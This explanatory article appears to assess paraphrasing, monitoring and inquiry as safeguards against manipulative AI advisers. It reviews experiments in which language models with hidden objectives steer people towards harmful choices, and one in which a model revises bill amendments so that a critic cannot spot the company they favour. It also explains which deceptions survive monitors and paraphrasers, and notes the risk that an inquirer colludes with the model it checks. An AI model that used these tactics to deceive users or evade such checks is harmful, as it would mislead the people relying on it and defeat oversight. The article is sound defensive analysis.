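# Paraphrasing and inquiry as defences against manipulative AI outputs: what each can and cannot catch

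## What are paraphrasing and inquiry, and what are they meant to stop?

Paraphrasing and inquiry are two proposed safeguards for people who take advice from an AI system, typically a large language model (a program that learns to write from vast amounts of text). Both place a second AI system between this adviser and the person. In paraphrasing, the second system rewords each message before the person sees it, trying to keep the meaning while removing the rhetoric. In inquiry, it challenges the adviser's claims and withholds those the adviser cannot support. Both aim to stop manipulation, which here means using changed incentives, persuasion or deception to influence a person's decision in a way that serves the influencer and harms the person or their organisation.

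*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues, 2025) proposes paraphrasing and inquiry together. It considers staff at an AI company who work with the company's own model, which may have acquired goals that nobody intended. The definitions fit a shopper or a hospital buyer just as well, though the source of the manipulation will often differ. For example, a shop's AI assistant may steer customers because its owner instructed it to.

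### What counts as manipulation

Dassanayake and colleagues sort manipulation by the way it acts on a decision. Suppose a bank's assistant steers a customer towards a savings account that suits the bank and not the customer. It could do so in any of these ways:

- Incentivisation changes what the customer stands to gain or lose. A gift card for opening the account is an inducement. A threat to withdraw the customer's overdraft is coercion.
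- Rational persuasion offers reasons that are valid or look valid. The assistant points out, correctly, that the account pays more interest than the customer's present one.
- Non-rational persuasion exploits emotional, social or cognitive biases. The assistant writes that all the smart savers have already switched.
- Explicit deception causes a false belief by stating something false, for instance that the account has no fees when it has several.
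- Implicit deception causes a false belief by leaving out contrary evidence. The assistant quotes the interest rate and never mentions that the bank locks the money away for five years.

Real attempts often mix several of these.

Oddly, the list includes rational persuasion, which many researchers would leave out. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) treat it as the opposite of manipulation. They say rational persuasion supplies relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, while manipulation exploits biases or misrepresents information in ways likely to degrade a person's decision-making. They also treat coercion as separate from manipulation. The 2025 taxonomy is broader because it is based on whom the outcome serves, so even a good argument can count as manipulation if it leads the reader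 to a harmful outcome.

A paraphraser that lets a sound argument through has failed only under the broader definition of manipulation, which can include sound argument. The two definitions are closer than they look, though, because El-Sayed and colleagues accept that rational persuasion can still do harm when the listener lacks a relevant fact. In their example, a person is persuaded, on good grounds, to give a child a nutritious meal, but has no way of knowing that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients.

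Both defences can be defined without settling what the adviser intends. In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Tarsney (2024) argues for defining AI deception without reference to intention, since researchers disagree about whether AI systems have intentions. He calls a statement deceptive if it leads people away from the beliefs they would endorse if they had all the relevant information and enough time to think. By this test, a true statement can be deceptive, as when a politician who knows that everyone will pay higher taxes says that "some people" may.

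### Whether it works on people

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment that gives an idea of the size of the problem. In it, 233 people consulted a chat agent that ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Some worked through three hypothetical purchases (a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication and an online clothes shop), and the others through three hypothetical emotional difficulties, such as a conflict with a close friend or criticism at work. Each problem had four options, one good and three harmful. For the purchases, the harmful options were a product that probably didn't exist, one that exceeded the budget, and one with a low entry price and lasting fees. Participants rated the options before and after talking with the agent for at least ten turns.

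The researchers assigned each participant one of three agents. The neutral agent had instructions to help the user. The manipulative agent had a hidden scoring rule that gave it 100 points for moving the user to one particular harmful option, 50 for any other harmful option, and none for the good one. The third agent had the same rule and a list of manipulation tactics from the psychological literature.

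| Share of decisions that shifted to a harmful option | Neutral agent | Manipulative agent | Manipulative agent with tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Emotional problems | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |

The neutral column shows that some people move towards a bad option even when the agent has no hidden goal. The effect of the hidden goal is therefore the difference between the manipulative and neutral columns, roughly 30 percentage points in both settings. In the purchase groups, 86.8% of participants with the manipulative agent called it helpful, and only 13.2% mentioned, without prompting, any sign that it was trying to influence them. The choices were hypothetical and the experiment used a single model, so the exact percentages may not hold for real decisions or other models.

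The list of tactics barely raised the rate of harmful shifts. The agent without the list could still flatter and reassure, so the experiment can't show how much rhetoric matters. In the purchase problems, 29.8% of the third agent's replies tied pleasant feelings to the harmful option, 23.1% drew attention away from its drawbacks and 15.8% recast drawbacks as benefits. Only 3.9% contained fabricated information, even though the agent had a strong incentive to lie.

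Later experiments gave participants a real stake in their choices. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people picked an e-book to receive, using either an ordinary search engine or a conversational agent on one of five frontier models. The researchers had randomly designated a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. People chose sponsored books 61.2% of the time when the agent promoted them, against 22.4% with search. Explicit "Sponsored" labels did not significantly reduce the effect. This is evidence of steering more than of harm, since a sponsored book isn't necessarily a bad one, but someone buying medical equipment could be steered in the same way and have more to lose.

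*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In conversations about public policy, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative cue, such as an appeal to fear or guilt, when its instructions called for such cues. The share fell to 8.8% when the model had only a covert goal and an instruction not to deceive. Both versions changed people's beliefs more than static information cards did, and the study found no significant difference between the two. Counting the visible cues in a message is therefore a poor way to judge its influence.

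### An invented message

Consider an invented case. A hospital buyer must choose between two infusion pumps, machines that feed drugs into a patient's vein at a set rate. The buyer asks an AI assistant, which replies:

> You clearly know this market better than most buyers, so you'll see at once why pump A is the one to buy. Only 1 in 500 fails in a year. At one hospital that switched to it, nurses set it up 40% faster than their old pump. Please don't wait, because every day of delay is a day your patients go without it.

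The assistant's operator earns a commission on pump A, but pump B would serve the hospital better. The assistant has access to files showing that pump A's true failure rate is 1 in 50. The files also show that the 40% figure is correct, but that five other hospitals timed the same task and found no gain. Finally, they show that the manufacturer recalled pump A last spring because of a faulty alarm.

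The flattery at the start and the hurry at the end are non-rational persuasion. The failure rate is explicit deception. The set-up time is harder to classify. It looks like rational persuasion because it is a true number and a relevant reason, but it is also implicit deception because it misleads by leaving out five other results. The message never mentions the recall, which is the simplest form of implicit deception. The message contains no incentivisation, such as an offer of a conference trip for the buyer.

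### How the defences work

The simplest system to add alongside the assistant is a monitor, which reads messages and flags suspect ones without questioning the assistant. The operator might respond to a flag by having the assistant write a new reply, or by having the flagged one paraphrased or questioned. Dassanayake and colleagues see monitoring more as a component of the other protocols than as an alternative to them.

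Paraphrasing can run on every message or only on those that a monitor has flagged. Either way, the second system rewrites the text, and the buyer never sees the original. Tarsney earlier proposed a different defensive system, which adds context to AI statements but leaves the statements unchanged.

Inquiry needs a second system, the inquirer, to ask questions, and a standard of proof, which the operator sets. The inquirer lets through only the claims that meet that standard. It may be another copy of the model being questioned or a weaker model, which Dassanayake and colleagues call "trusted" because they assume it lacks the ability to scheme. They expect questioning everything to be far too expensive, so they would reserve inquiry for claims that look false and for load-bearing claims, those on which the reader's decision depends. The failure rate in the pump message is a load-bearing claim,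 unlike the compliment.

A practical weakness of all these defences is that they work only on the channels where they are installed. A paraphraser on the chat window does nothing about an email the assistant sends to the same buyer.

Dassanayake and colleagues expect each defence to be good at different things:

| Type of manipulation | Monitor | Paraphrasing | Inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentivisation | Most effective here | Very ineffective | No prediction |
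| Non-rational persuasion | Harder, but possible | Most effective here | No prediction |
| Rational persuasion | Very hard to flag | Very ineffective | No prediction |
| Explicit deception | Hard unless the monitor knows the truth | Very ineffective | Most valuable here |
| Implicit deception | Harder still | Very ineffective | Harder than explicit deception |

The monitor's column is based on the reasoning that a bribe or a threat usually has to appear in the text, where another system can read it, though a veiled threat might slip by. Flattery and pressure also leave traces, but a monitor may miss a bias that nobody has documented. Sound argument looks exactly like what people want from an adviser. A monitor checking for deception can only read the text, so it can't tell that "1 in 500" is wrong unless it already knows the real rate, and it can catch the missing recall only by noticing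 that the text leaves it out.

Non-rational persuasion often works through how a message presents information, which paraphrasing changes. Inducement, rational persuasion and deception work largely through what the message means, so a paraphrase that preserves the meaning preserves them too. (The paper mentions inducement here but not threats, which survive rewording for the same reason bribes do.) If this prediction is right, the buyer would no longer see the flattery or the pressure to hurry, but would still read that 1 pump in 500 fails.

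Inquiry is meant to catch that number, because an adviser that has made up a failure rate should struggle to support it when another system asks for evidence. The recall is harder to catch, because the inquirer must first realise that something is missing, which requires the same information as the assistant has. Even then, a weaker inquirer might not see what the information implies. Dassanayake and colleagues also note that inquiry carries a much greater risk of collusion than monitoring does, because the inquirer talks with the system it checks, and two copies of one model could use that exchange to collude.

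Good experimental evidence supports a defence similar to the monitor. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people sought advice from a model with a harmful hidden objective. Some of them used an interface that labelled and explained manipulative tactics in the model's replies during the conversation, and named the hidden incentive the tactics might serve. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the model's objective than those of people without the interface. The result doesn't transfer to paraphrasing or inquiry. Participants still read the manipulative text, and any pushback against the model came from them, not from a second system that could hold claims back. The warning about a hidden incentive may also explain much of the effect, and a paraphrase gives the reader no such warning.

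Dassanayake and colleagues (2025) make predictions about paraphrasing and inquiry but report no results. They say that nobody has yet shown empirically how well their protocols work, and they make such tests a priority for future research. Their predictions for paraphrasing also depend on a fairly clean split between how a message is worded and what it claims. The last line of the pump message is harder to split. "Every day of delay is a day your patients go without it" is pressure, which a paraphraser should remove, but it also suggests that the patients need pump A, which is a claim about the hospital that a paraphraser should keep.

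## What does a faithful paraphrase change, and why does deception survive it?

Pressure and claims are hard to separate throughout the pump message, not only in its last line. A faithful paraphrase rewords a message but keeps everything it says, so it can remove only what lies outside the claims. How well it protects the buyer depends on how much of the manipulation is outside them.

### What the paraphraser keeps and drops

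Dassanayake and colleagues specify the paraphraser's task only in outline. An operator would have to turn it into an instruction, perhaps to restate every claim, figure and recommendation in neutral language and leave out praise, emotional appeals and pressure. For the pump message, the result might look like this:

> The assistant recommends pump A. One in 500 of these pumps fails in a year. Nurses at one hospital that switched to pump A set it up 40% faster than their old pump. A hospital's patients will not have pump A until that hospital buys it.

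The paraphrase removes the compliment, the plea not to wait, and the word "only", which made 1 in 500 sound small. The last sentence is no longer persuasive, since it would be true of any pump the hospital hasn't bought.

Even this mild rewording isn't strictly faithful. "You clearly know this market better than most buyers" is a statement about the buyer, which a complete paraphrase would keep. To remove flattery, the paraphraser has to drop content that it judges irrelevant to the choice. That is easy with a compliment but would be harder with a line such as "your head of nursing will be delighted", which might be flattery or useful information about a colleague whose opinion counts.

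The operator also has to choose which messages to reword. Paraphrasing only the messages that a monitor flags can't help with anything the monitor misses. If monitors turn out to be best at spotting bribes and threats, the messages they flag most reliably would be the ones paraphrasing can do least about. Rewording every message therefore looks like the better choice against flattery and pressure, although it takes more compute and makes honest advice blander too.

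### Checking that the meaning has stayed the same

The strictest automatic check uses entailment. One text entails another if anyone who accepts the first must also accept the second. A model trained to detect entailment tests the original and the paraphrase in both directions. The paraphraser has added nothing if the original entails the paraphrase, and has lost nothing if the paraphrase entails the original. "Only 1 in 500 fails in a year" and "the yearly failure rate is 0.2%" should pass both ways. "Fewer than 1 in 100 fail in a year" passes only one way, because it follows from the original but a reader couldn't recover the 1 in 500 figure from it.

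Applied strictly, this check would reject the flat version of the pump message, because it doesn't entail that the buyer knows the market well. To remove the flattery, an operator has to relax the rule against losing anything. They could enforce it only for claims about the products, but someone would then have to decide which claims those are.

Embedding similarity is cheaper and looser. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with related meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, u and v:

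cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

A value near 1 means that the texts are closely related, but not necessarily equivalent. "1 in 500 fails" and "1 in 50 fails" share a topic and nearly all their words, so they tend to score high, even though the difference could change a buyer's decision. The method will usually catch a paraphrase that goes off topic, but it may miss a changed number.

Human judges can catch both kinds of error, but they are too slow to read every message, so an operator would probably have them audit a sample or use their verdicts to calibrate the automatic checks.

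All of these methods check the paraphrase against the original, and none checks either text against the facts, so a paraphraser that scores better on them also preserves false claims more reliably. If the assistant writes that 1 pump in 500 fails when the true rate is 1 in 50, a paraphrase that repeats the wrong figure passes, and one that corrects it fails.

### What models do when asked only to paraphrase

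A paraphrase used as a defence must remove rhetoric as well as preserve meaning. The closest evidence on removing rhetoric comes from *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language* (Pauli, Augenstein and Assent, 2024), which introduces Persuasive-Pairs, a dataset of 2,697 pairs of short English texts. One text in each pair came from a source that already contained persuasion: propaganda in news articles, clickbait, appeals for charity, US presidential debates, or a Reddit forum where people try to change each other's minds. The other was a rewrite by GPT-4, LLaMA 3 or Mixtral 8x7B. The models were told to make the text more persuasive in half of the rewrites and less persuasive in the other half.

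Three people judged each pair. They chose the text with the more persuasive language and rated the difference as marginal, moderate or heavy, which gives a scale from −3 to 3 with no zero. Their agreement was reasonably good, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

These rewrites don't show what a plain paraphrase does, because each followed an instruction about persuasion. The researchers used the pairs to train a scoring model, whose predictions correlated closely with the human ratings (a rank correlation of 0.845). They then applied it to 200 new texts, which they asked five models to paraphrase without mentioning persuasion. All five reduced the persuasive language on average. People also rated a batch of LLaMA 3's neutral paraphrases and judged the originals more persuasive by an average of 1.13 points, slightly above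 "marginally".

That is encouraging, but not every rewording makes a message less persuasive. The researchers had picked texts that were already persuasive, so there was more room for the persuasion to fall than to rise. The role they gave the model also mattered a great deal. When LLaMA 3's instructions cast it as a tabloid journalist, its typical "neutral" paraphrase was more persuasive than the original. Among three right-wing politician roles, only the most moderate reduced persuasive language on average. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently, but an operator should still test the instructions given to the paraphraser.

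Pauli and colleagues measured how persuasive the language sounded, not whether anyone's beliefs changed. They also didn't check the rewrites for fabricated content, which is a larger gap when judging faithfulness. Their vocabulary analysis suggests how easily the meaning can shift. In the rewrites that followed an instruction about persuasion, the words most typical of the less persuasive versions included "might be", "potentially", "some" and "it seems", while "every", "must" and "absolutely" were typical of the more persuasive ones. Some of these words only set the tone, but replacing "every" with "some" or adding "might" changes a claim. A paraphraser that turned "1 in 500 fails" into "it seems that some might fail" would make the text less persuasive by weakening the claim, and it would weaken an honest adviser's claims in the same way.

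### Why a false claim survives

Suppose that a paraphraser works perfectly, so that it removes all the rhetoric and keeps all the claims. A little notation makes clear what it still can't do. Let s be the content of a message and r its style, and let B(s, r) be how strongly the reader believes, after reading it, that pump A is the one to buy. Let t be the content that an honest and complete message would have, and n a neutral style. The damage done by the manipulative message is the gap between the belief it produces and the belief that the honest, neutral message would have produced:

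B(s, r) − B(t, n) = [B(s, r) − B(s, n)] + [B(s, n) − B(t, n)]

The first bracket on the right-hand side is the damage due to style, and the second is the damage due to content. A faithful paraphrase replaces r with n and leaves s unchanged, so at best it reduces the style part to zero. It doesn't affect the content part, because the style there is already neutral.

In an invented example, the buyer is 90% confident in pump A after reading the original message, but would be 80% confident after a neutral paraphrase and 20% confident after an honest message. The damage is 70 percentage points, and paraphrasing removes 10 of them. If the facts in the message were sound and flattery caused most of the unwarranted confidence, paraphrasing could remove nearly all the damage. Some readers distrust a gushing message, and for them a neutral paraphrase makes the damage worse.

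The equation is an identity, so it holds even if style and content interact, for example if flattery helps a weak claim more than a strong one. But it assumes that s and r can be cleanly separated, and that is doubtful in some of the cases below.

To reduce the content part, the paraphraser would have to change s, and for that it would need to know what is false. Suppose the assistants at two hospitals send the same sentence, "Only 1 in 500 fails in a year", about different pumps, and it is true only at the first hospital. A paraphraser that works from the text alone has no basis for treating the two messages differently. Deleting the figure would deprive the first hospital's buyer of a good reason, while keeping it would leave the second hospital's buyer with a falsehood. Telling the cases apart requires information from outside the message, such as a test report. A system that uses such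 information to correct claims is a fact-checker, even if it is called a paraphraser.

An operator might well want the second system to check facts too, and it could consult the pump files and correct errors as it rewords. But the protection against false claims would then come from the files, and the system could provide it without changing the tone of the text.

Applied to the pump message, the argument gives these results:

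| Part of the message | Where its influence lies | What the buyer reads after a faithful paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Compliment and plea not to wait | Mostly style | Neither, if the paraphraser may drop remarks about the buyer |
| Failure rate of 1 in 500 | False content | 1 in 500, when the truth is 1 in 50 |
| Set-up 40% faster at one hospital | True but selective content | The 40% figure, without the five hospitals that found no gain |
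| Last spring's recall | Missing content | Nothing about the recall |

The recall is the clearest case, because the message never mentions it and so there is nothing to reword. Even if a paraphraser knew about the recall and mentioned it, the paraphrase would fail the entailment check for adding information.

### Misleading with true statements

The sentence about the set-up time is true, but its implicature misleads the buyer. An implicature, a term introduced by the philosopher H. P. Grice, is something that a statement conveys in its context without saying it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* gives an example in which Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and she answers that she has to work. Barb conveys that she isn't going but doesn't say so. If she does have to work but is going anyway, she has misled Alan without lying to him.

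The 40% figure works in a similar way. When the buyer asks which pump to choose and the assistant mentions a saving at one hospital, the buyer concludes that other hospitals can expect a similar saving. Grice traced such conclusions to an expectation that speakers cooperate by being truthful, relevant, clear and as informative as the conversation requires. A cooperative adviser who knew of five hospitals with no gain would have mentioned them. An uncooperative adviser can exploit this expectation. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, a prosecutor asks a defendant whether he was in the bank on the day of the robbery, and he replies, "I took my mother to the hospital that day." He may say this because he hopes the jury will wrongly conclude that he wasn't at the bank.

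Rewording does little against this. Grice observed that most conversational implicatures, the kind that depend on context, are tied to what someone says rather than how they word it. Linguists call them non-detachable because a paraphrase usually carries the same implicature. If the defendant had said, "My mother needed to go to the hospital that day, so I drove her," the jury would have drawn the same conclusion. Similarly, "a hospital that adopted pump A recorded a 40% reduction in set-up time" is a reasonable paraphrase of the assistant's sentence and just as misleading. Allott (2018) treats non-detachability as a typical property of these implicatures rather than a fail-safe test, so there will be exceptions.

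Context helps explain why the implicature is so hard to remove. If Alan had asked Barb what she was doing that day, the same answer would have meant that she was going to work and implied nothing about a party. In the pump case, much of the meaning comes from the buyer's question and trust in the assistant, and a paraphraser changes neither.

A paraphraser has more success with implicatures that depend on the choice of words or their order. Grice's expectation of clarity covers brevity and orderly presentation, and a speaker can convey something by departing from them. "Nurses switched to pump A and made fewer mistakes" suggests that the switch came first and caused the improvement. "Nurses made fewer mistakes and switched to pump A" reports the same two facts without that suggestion. (It may introduce a different one, which is a risk with any rewording.)

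Single words can also carry an implicature through their conventional meaning. "Pump B is cheap but reliable" suggests that cheap pumps tend to be unreliable, whereas "cheap and reliable" doesn't. The linguist Rett (2020) states the common view that such conventional implicatures are detachable. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Implicature*, the philosopher Wayne Davis objects to Grice's own use of "detachable" for them, because the word's meaning produces the implicature and a speaker who drops the word no longer says the same thing. The disagreement is about what counts as the same meaning. A faithful paraphraser may replace "but" with "and" if the two sentences only need to be true in the same circumstances, but not if the full meaning of each word counts. On either view, the buyer benefits from losing the slant against cheap pumps.

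A paraphraser has one easy way to weaken the misleading figure without knowing the facts. A speaker can cancel a conversational implicature by adding to what they said. Barb could have continued, "But I might be able to leave early." A paraphraser could similarly add, "The message includes no results from other hospitals." That is true whether or not such results exist, so the paraphraser doesn't need the files.

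A paraphrase that adds a caveat is no longer faithful, and it resembles the defence that Tarsney proposed, in which a second system adds context. An honest assistant that cited one hospital because only one had run the test would get the same caveat as a dishonest one. The paraphraser must also first work out which conclusions the reader is likely to draw, and there is no mechanical rule for this. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, people who hear "some athletes smoke" often conclude that not all athletes do. Grice's reasoning, applied mechanically, would also lead them to conclude that it isn't true that several athletes smoke, but hardly anyone draws that conclusion. A good language model can probably guess the right inference much of the time. Attaching a caveat to every sentence would avoid the guesswork, but readers would soon learn to skip the caveats.

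### Framing

Paraphrasing has a better chance against framing, at least in part. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people for certain, while the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain option. Another group read the same outcomes described as deaths. Under the first programme, 400 people would die for certain, while under the second there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option.

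Since the problem fixes the total at 600, "200 will be saved" and "400 will die" appear to entail each other. If they do, each is a faithful paraphrase of the other, and the frame is part of the message's style. A paraphraser can therefore change the frame, but the neutral style n in the equation may not exist, because a sentence about the programme has to mention survivors, deaths or both. If the assistant picks the frame that suits it, the paraphraser can repeat that frame or switch to the opposite one and still pass every check for sameness of meaning, though switching may make the reader lean the other way.

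Giving both numbers is probably the best a paraphraser can do. "Of the 600 people, 200 live and 400 die" favours neither description, and neither does "1 pump in 500 fails and 499 don't". Unlike correcting a false claim, this takes only arithmetic. The operator would have to ask for it explicitly, because a faithful paraphraser has no other reason to add the second number.

Two complications limit the gain. Some readers may take "200 will be saved" to mean at least 200 and "400 will die" to mean at least 400. If so, the two descriptions don't convey quite the same thing, and part of the framing effect is an implicature. Other frames depend on a number that the message leaves out. "Pump A halves the risk of an alarm fault" could describe a fall from 2 in 10 to 1 in 10, or from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000. The paraphraser can't supply the baseline from the text, so this frame survives for the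 same reason as the missing recall.

### Crowds and deadlines

Dassanayake and colleagues predict that paraphrasing works best against non-rational persuasion. This is plausible for appeals that work through tone, but many of the most familiar appeals are claims. "Nine in ten hospitals in your region have already switched" exploits the tendency to follow a crowd, and "The price goes up on Friday" exploits the fear of missing out. A faithful paraphrase keeps both claims, and it should, because if they are true the buyer may need to know them.

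In the appendix to the same paper, Dassanayake and colleagues list dozens of manipulation techniques and assign each to a type. They mark manufactured social proof and appeals to scarcity as "combined", which means that these techniques draw on more than one type. They class an invented crisis, which creates urgency, as explicit deception. Their reasoning supports a narrower prediction, that paraphrasing should do little about the false part of any of these techniques.

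Other techniques on the list work across a whole conversation. An adviser can get someone to agree to small requests that lead to larger ones, or repeat an idea until it becomes familiar. The paper classes both as non-rational persuasion. A system that faithfully rewords one message at a time keeps each request and repetition, so the pattern still reaches the reader.

How much this matters depends on what manipulative systems write. In the experiment by Sabour and colleagues, the agent with the list of tactics often drew attention away from drawbacks or recast them as benefits. Both involve choosing what to say as well as how to say it. A system that learned that paraphrasing removes its compliments could also shift towards these tactics, which a faithful paraphraser has to preserve.

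### Strategic phrasing in legislation

Careful phrasing can also serve a hidden purpose without any visible rhetoric. In *Deception in Reinforced Autonomous Agents*, Dogra, Pillutla and colleagues (2024) had one language model play a corporate lobbyist. It received a summary of a real bill from the US Congress and a description of a real company, then drafted an amendment that would benefit the company without revealing this. A second model, the critic, read the amendment along with descriptions of that company and several others whose business was related to the bill, and tried to identify which company would benefit most. If the critic chose correctly, it explained its reasoning, and the lobbyist used the explanation to revise the amendment, up to twice. The experiment used about 4,500 pairings of a bill with a company.

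The researchers give the example of a company that uses stem cells to treat heart conditions. An early draft directs research funding towards cardiovascular disease, and the critic identifies the company. The revised draft directs the funding towards regenerative medicine, which still covers the company's work, but the critic no longer identifies the company.

When the largest model, Qwen 72B, played both roles, the critic identified the right company in 83.7% of first drafts. After two revisions, that rate dropped by 42.4 percentage points, while the share of intended benefits that the amendments still delivered fell only from 96.1% to 83.5%. A model judged the benefits, but people who reviewed 100 of the cases reached similar totals.

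The experiment didn't include a paraphraser, but the effect of one is fairly easy to predict. Revising "cardiovascular disease" to "regenerative medicine" changed what the law would fund while keeping the benefit to the company. A faithful paraphrase would have to keep "regenerative medicine", so the company would still benefit. The title of the published version (2025), *Language Models can Subtly Deceive Without Lying*, is accurate because the lobbyist chose, from several things it could truthfully propose, one that suited the company without appearing to.

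Knowledge of the companies helped the critic. In a smaller test with a mid-sized model, Dogra and colleagues removed the business descriptions and left only the names, and identification fell from 62.1% to 49.5%. This fits the argument that a reader or checker needs outside information to detect deception in a message whose wording is unremarkable.

The numbers don't carry over to human readers, because the critics were language models from 2024 or earlier and knew to look for a beneficiary, which a legislator might not. Some of the drop in identification may also not be due to deception. A more broadly worded amendment can help another company more than the intended one, and a critic that names the other company is then right about who gains most.

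### Whether plain wording exposes a false claim

A defender of paraphrasing could answer that plain wording helps more than this argument suggests. Without the compliment and the time pressure, the buyer sees a few bare claims and has time to look into them. A failure rate with no source looks less convincing on its own than it does in a warm, confident paragraph. The neutral version lowers the buyer's belief in the false figure by prompting a check, which is an effect of style in the notation above.

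The argument does not rule that out, and it may well happen for claims the buyer can check. A buyer with the manufacturer's failure data can discover that 1 in 500 is wrong, but a buyer with nothing to check the figure against can't tell it from a true one. The recall is even harder to detect, because the plain version gives no more hint of it than the original did.

Plain wording could also make a false claim more believable. Flattery and pressure are warning signs to an alert reader, and a paraphraser removes these signs along with their persuasive effect. The neutral text may look more like a reference book than a sales pitch. Losing these signs may matter little in practice, because few shoppers in Sabour and colleagues' experiment seemed to notice them.

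A model's rewording isn't necessarily plainer, either. In Pauli and colleagues' comparison, the original texts averaged 68.1 on the Flesch reading-ease scale, where higher scores mean easier text and 60 to 70 counts as plain English. The rewrites averaged 51.2. The model's instructions for those rewrites concerned persuasion and length, so a paraphraser told to write simply might do better.

The objection does suggest a more useful format. The paraphraser could put each claim on its own line with whatever evidence the message offers for it, such as "Yearly failure rate: 1 in 500. Source: none given." It wouldn't need to know whether the figure is true, and the buyer would see at a glance which claims needed checking. An assistant could defeat the format by inventing a source, which a faithful paraphraser would copy. The paraphrase would also still omit the recall. Even if the operator had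 thought to include a line for safety recalls in every message, that line could only read "not mentioned".

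## How much of an AI's influence lies in its wording?

In the invented example of the pump buyer, style accounted for 10 of the 70 points of damage. The real share could be much larger or smaller, and paraphrasing can prevent at most that share of the damage. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which AI systems tried to persuade people and researchers examined what the messages contained. Most of these experiments concern political opinions, so they are only a rough guide to how a buyer responds to advice.

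### Counting claims

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in Britain. Participants rated their agreement with a political opinion on a 100-point scale before and after chatting with one of 19 language models, which argued for a set position on one of 707 issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

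Each model also received one of eight instructions on how to persuade, such as to supply facts and evidence, tell stories, appeal to the listener's moral values, or draw out the listener's views before arguing. A basic instruction was just to be as persuasive as possible. The instruction to use facts worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction. Appealing to moral values and drawing out the listener's views first both did worse than the basic instruction.

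GPT-4o then counted the checkable claims in the conversations. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion. That is discouraging for paraphrasing, because a faithful paraphrase keeps every claim. But the association doesn't show that the claims themselves persuaded people. An instruction to use facts may also make a model sound more expert, and a paraphraser might remove some of that expert tone.

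Hackenburg and colleagues also estimate that the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion between their conditions, where a condition is a combination of model, training, instruction and so on. This doesn't mean that claims produced 44% of the persuasive effect and wording the other 56%. The calculation compares three statistical models of people's final opinions, and amounts to:

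share explained = (R²(claims) − R²(baseline)) / (R²(best) − R²(baseline))

R² is the proportion of the variation in opinions that a model accounts for. The baseline model leaves out the number of claims. The "claims" model adds the number of claims predicted for each condition, and the "best" model also adds a direct prediction of how persuasive each condition is.

Variation between conditions doesn't reflect anything that all the conditions have in common. Suppose that every model wrote in the same warm, confident tone, and that this tone added 4 points in every condition. Removing it would eliminate more than two-fifths of the average effect of 9.4 points, yet the tone would explain none of the variation. The same is true of the effect of having at least a few claims in every conversation. The 56% of the variation that claims don't explain isn't all due to wording, since it also covers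 such things as how good the arguments were. Among models that had received their developers' own training, the share explained by claims rose to 75%.

The more persuasive settings also tended to be less accurate. For a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the instruction to use facts cut the share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. In the conditions the researchers identified as most persuasive, models made 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16.0%. That is six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

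### Holding the AI to human speed

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a later study, came closer to testing the cause. It compared frontier models with elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, and the AI won by 4.6 points. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and its effect fell by 4.2 points, which left it level with debaters who had received extra coaching.

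Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well (R² = 0.89), though each additional claim added less as the number grew. When the AI made 25 fewer claims, its persuasive effect fell by about 0.17 points per claim, less than the 0.30 in the 2025 experiments. A paraphraser that dropped a few minor claims from a dense message would therefore probably make little difference.

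The limit changed length and speed as well as claims, so its effect can't be attributed to any one of them. Two findings suggest that claims mattered most. The number of claims was more strongly associated with persuasion than the number of words in an analysis that included both. The limit also lowered people's ratings of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points each, but lowered their enjoyment and their sense of being understood by only 6 or 7.

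An AI's word count can also fall by more than its number of claims. *Just the Facts* (2026) studied conversations in which an AI disputes conspiracy theories. Instructing the AI to be concise cut its words by 52% but its claims by only about a third. A faithful paraphraser that trimmed padding would keep all the claims.

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that making more claims may persuade more because each claim adds a little, because a longer list is more likely to include an argument the listener finds convincing, or because people take the number of claims as a sign of a strong case. If the last explanation is right, piling up claims exploits a cognitive bias and counts as non-rational persuasion. A faithful paraphrase would preserve this effect, even though non-rational persuasion is the type that paraphrasing should handle best. A system that passed on only the claims essential to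 the argument might weaken the effect, but it would be a summariser, and it would have to decide what the buyer needs to know.

Readers didn't make up for the lack of a filter. Their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. They were reading ordinary persuasive prose, so plainer wording might still make them more suspicious, but this result gives little reason to count on that.

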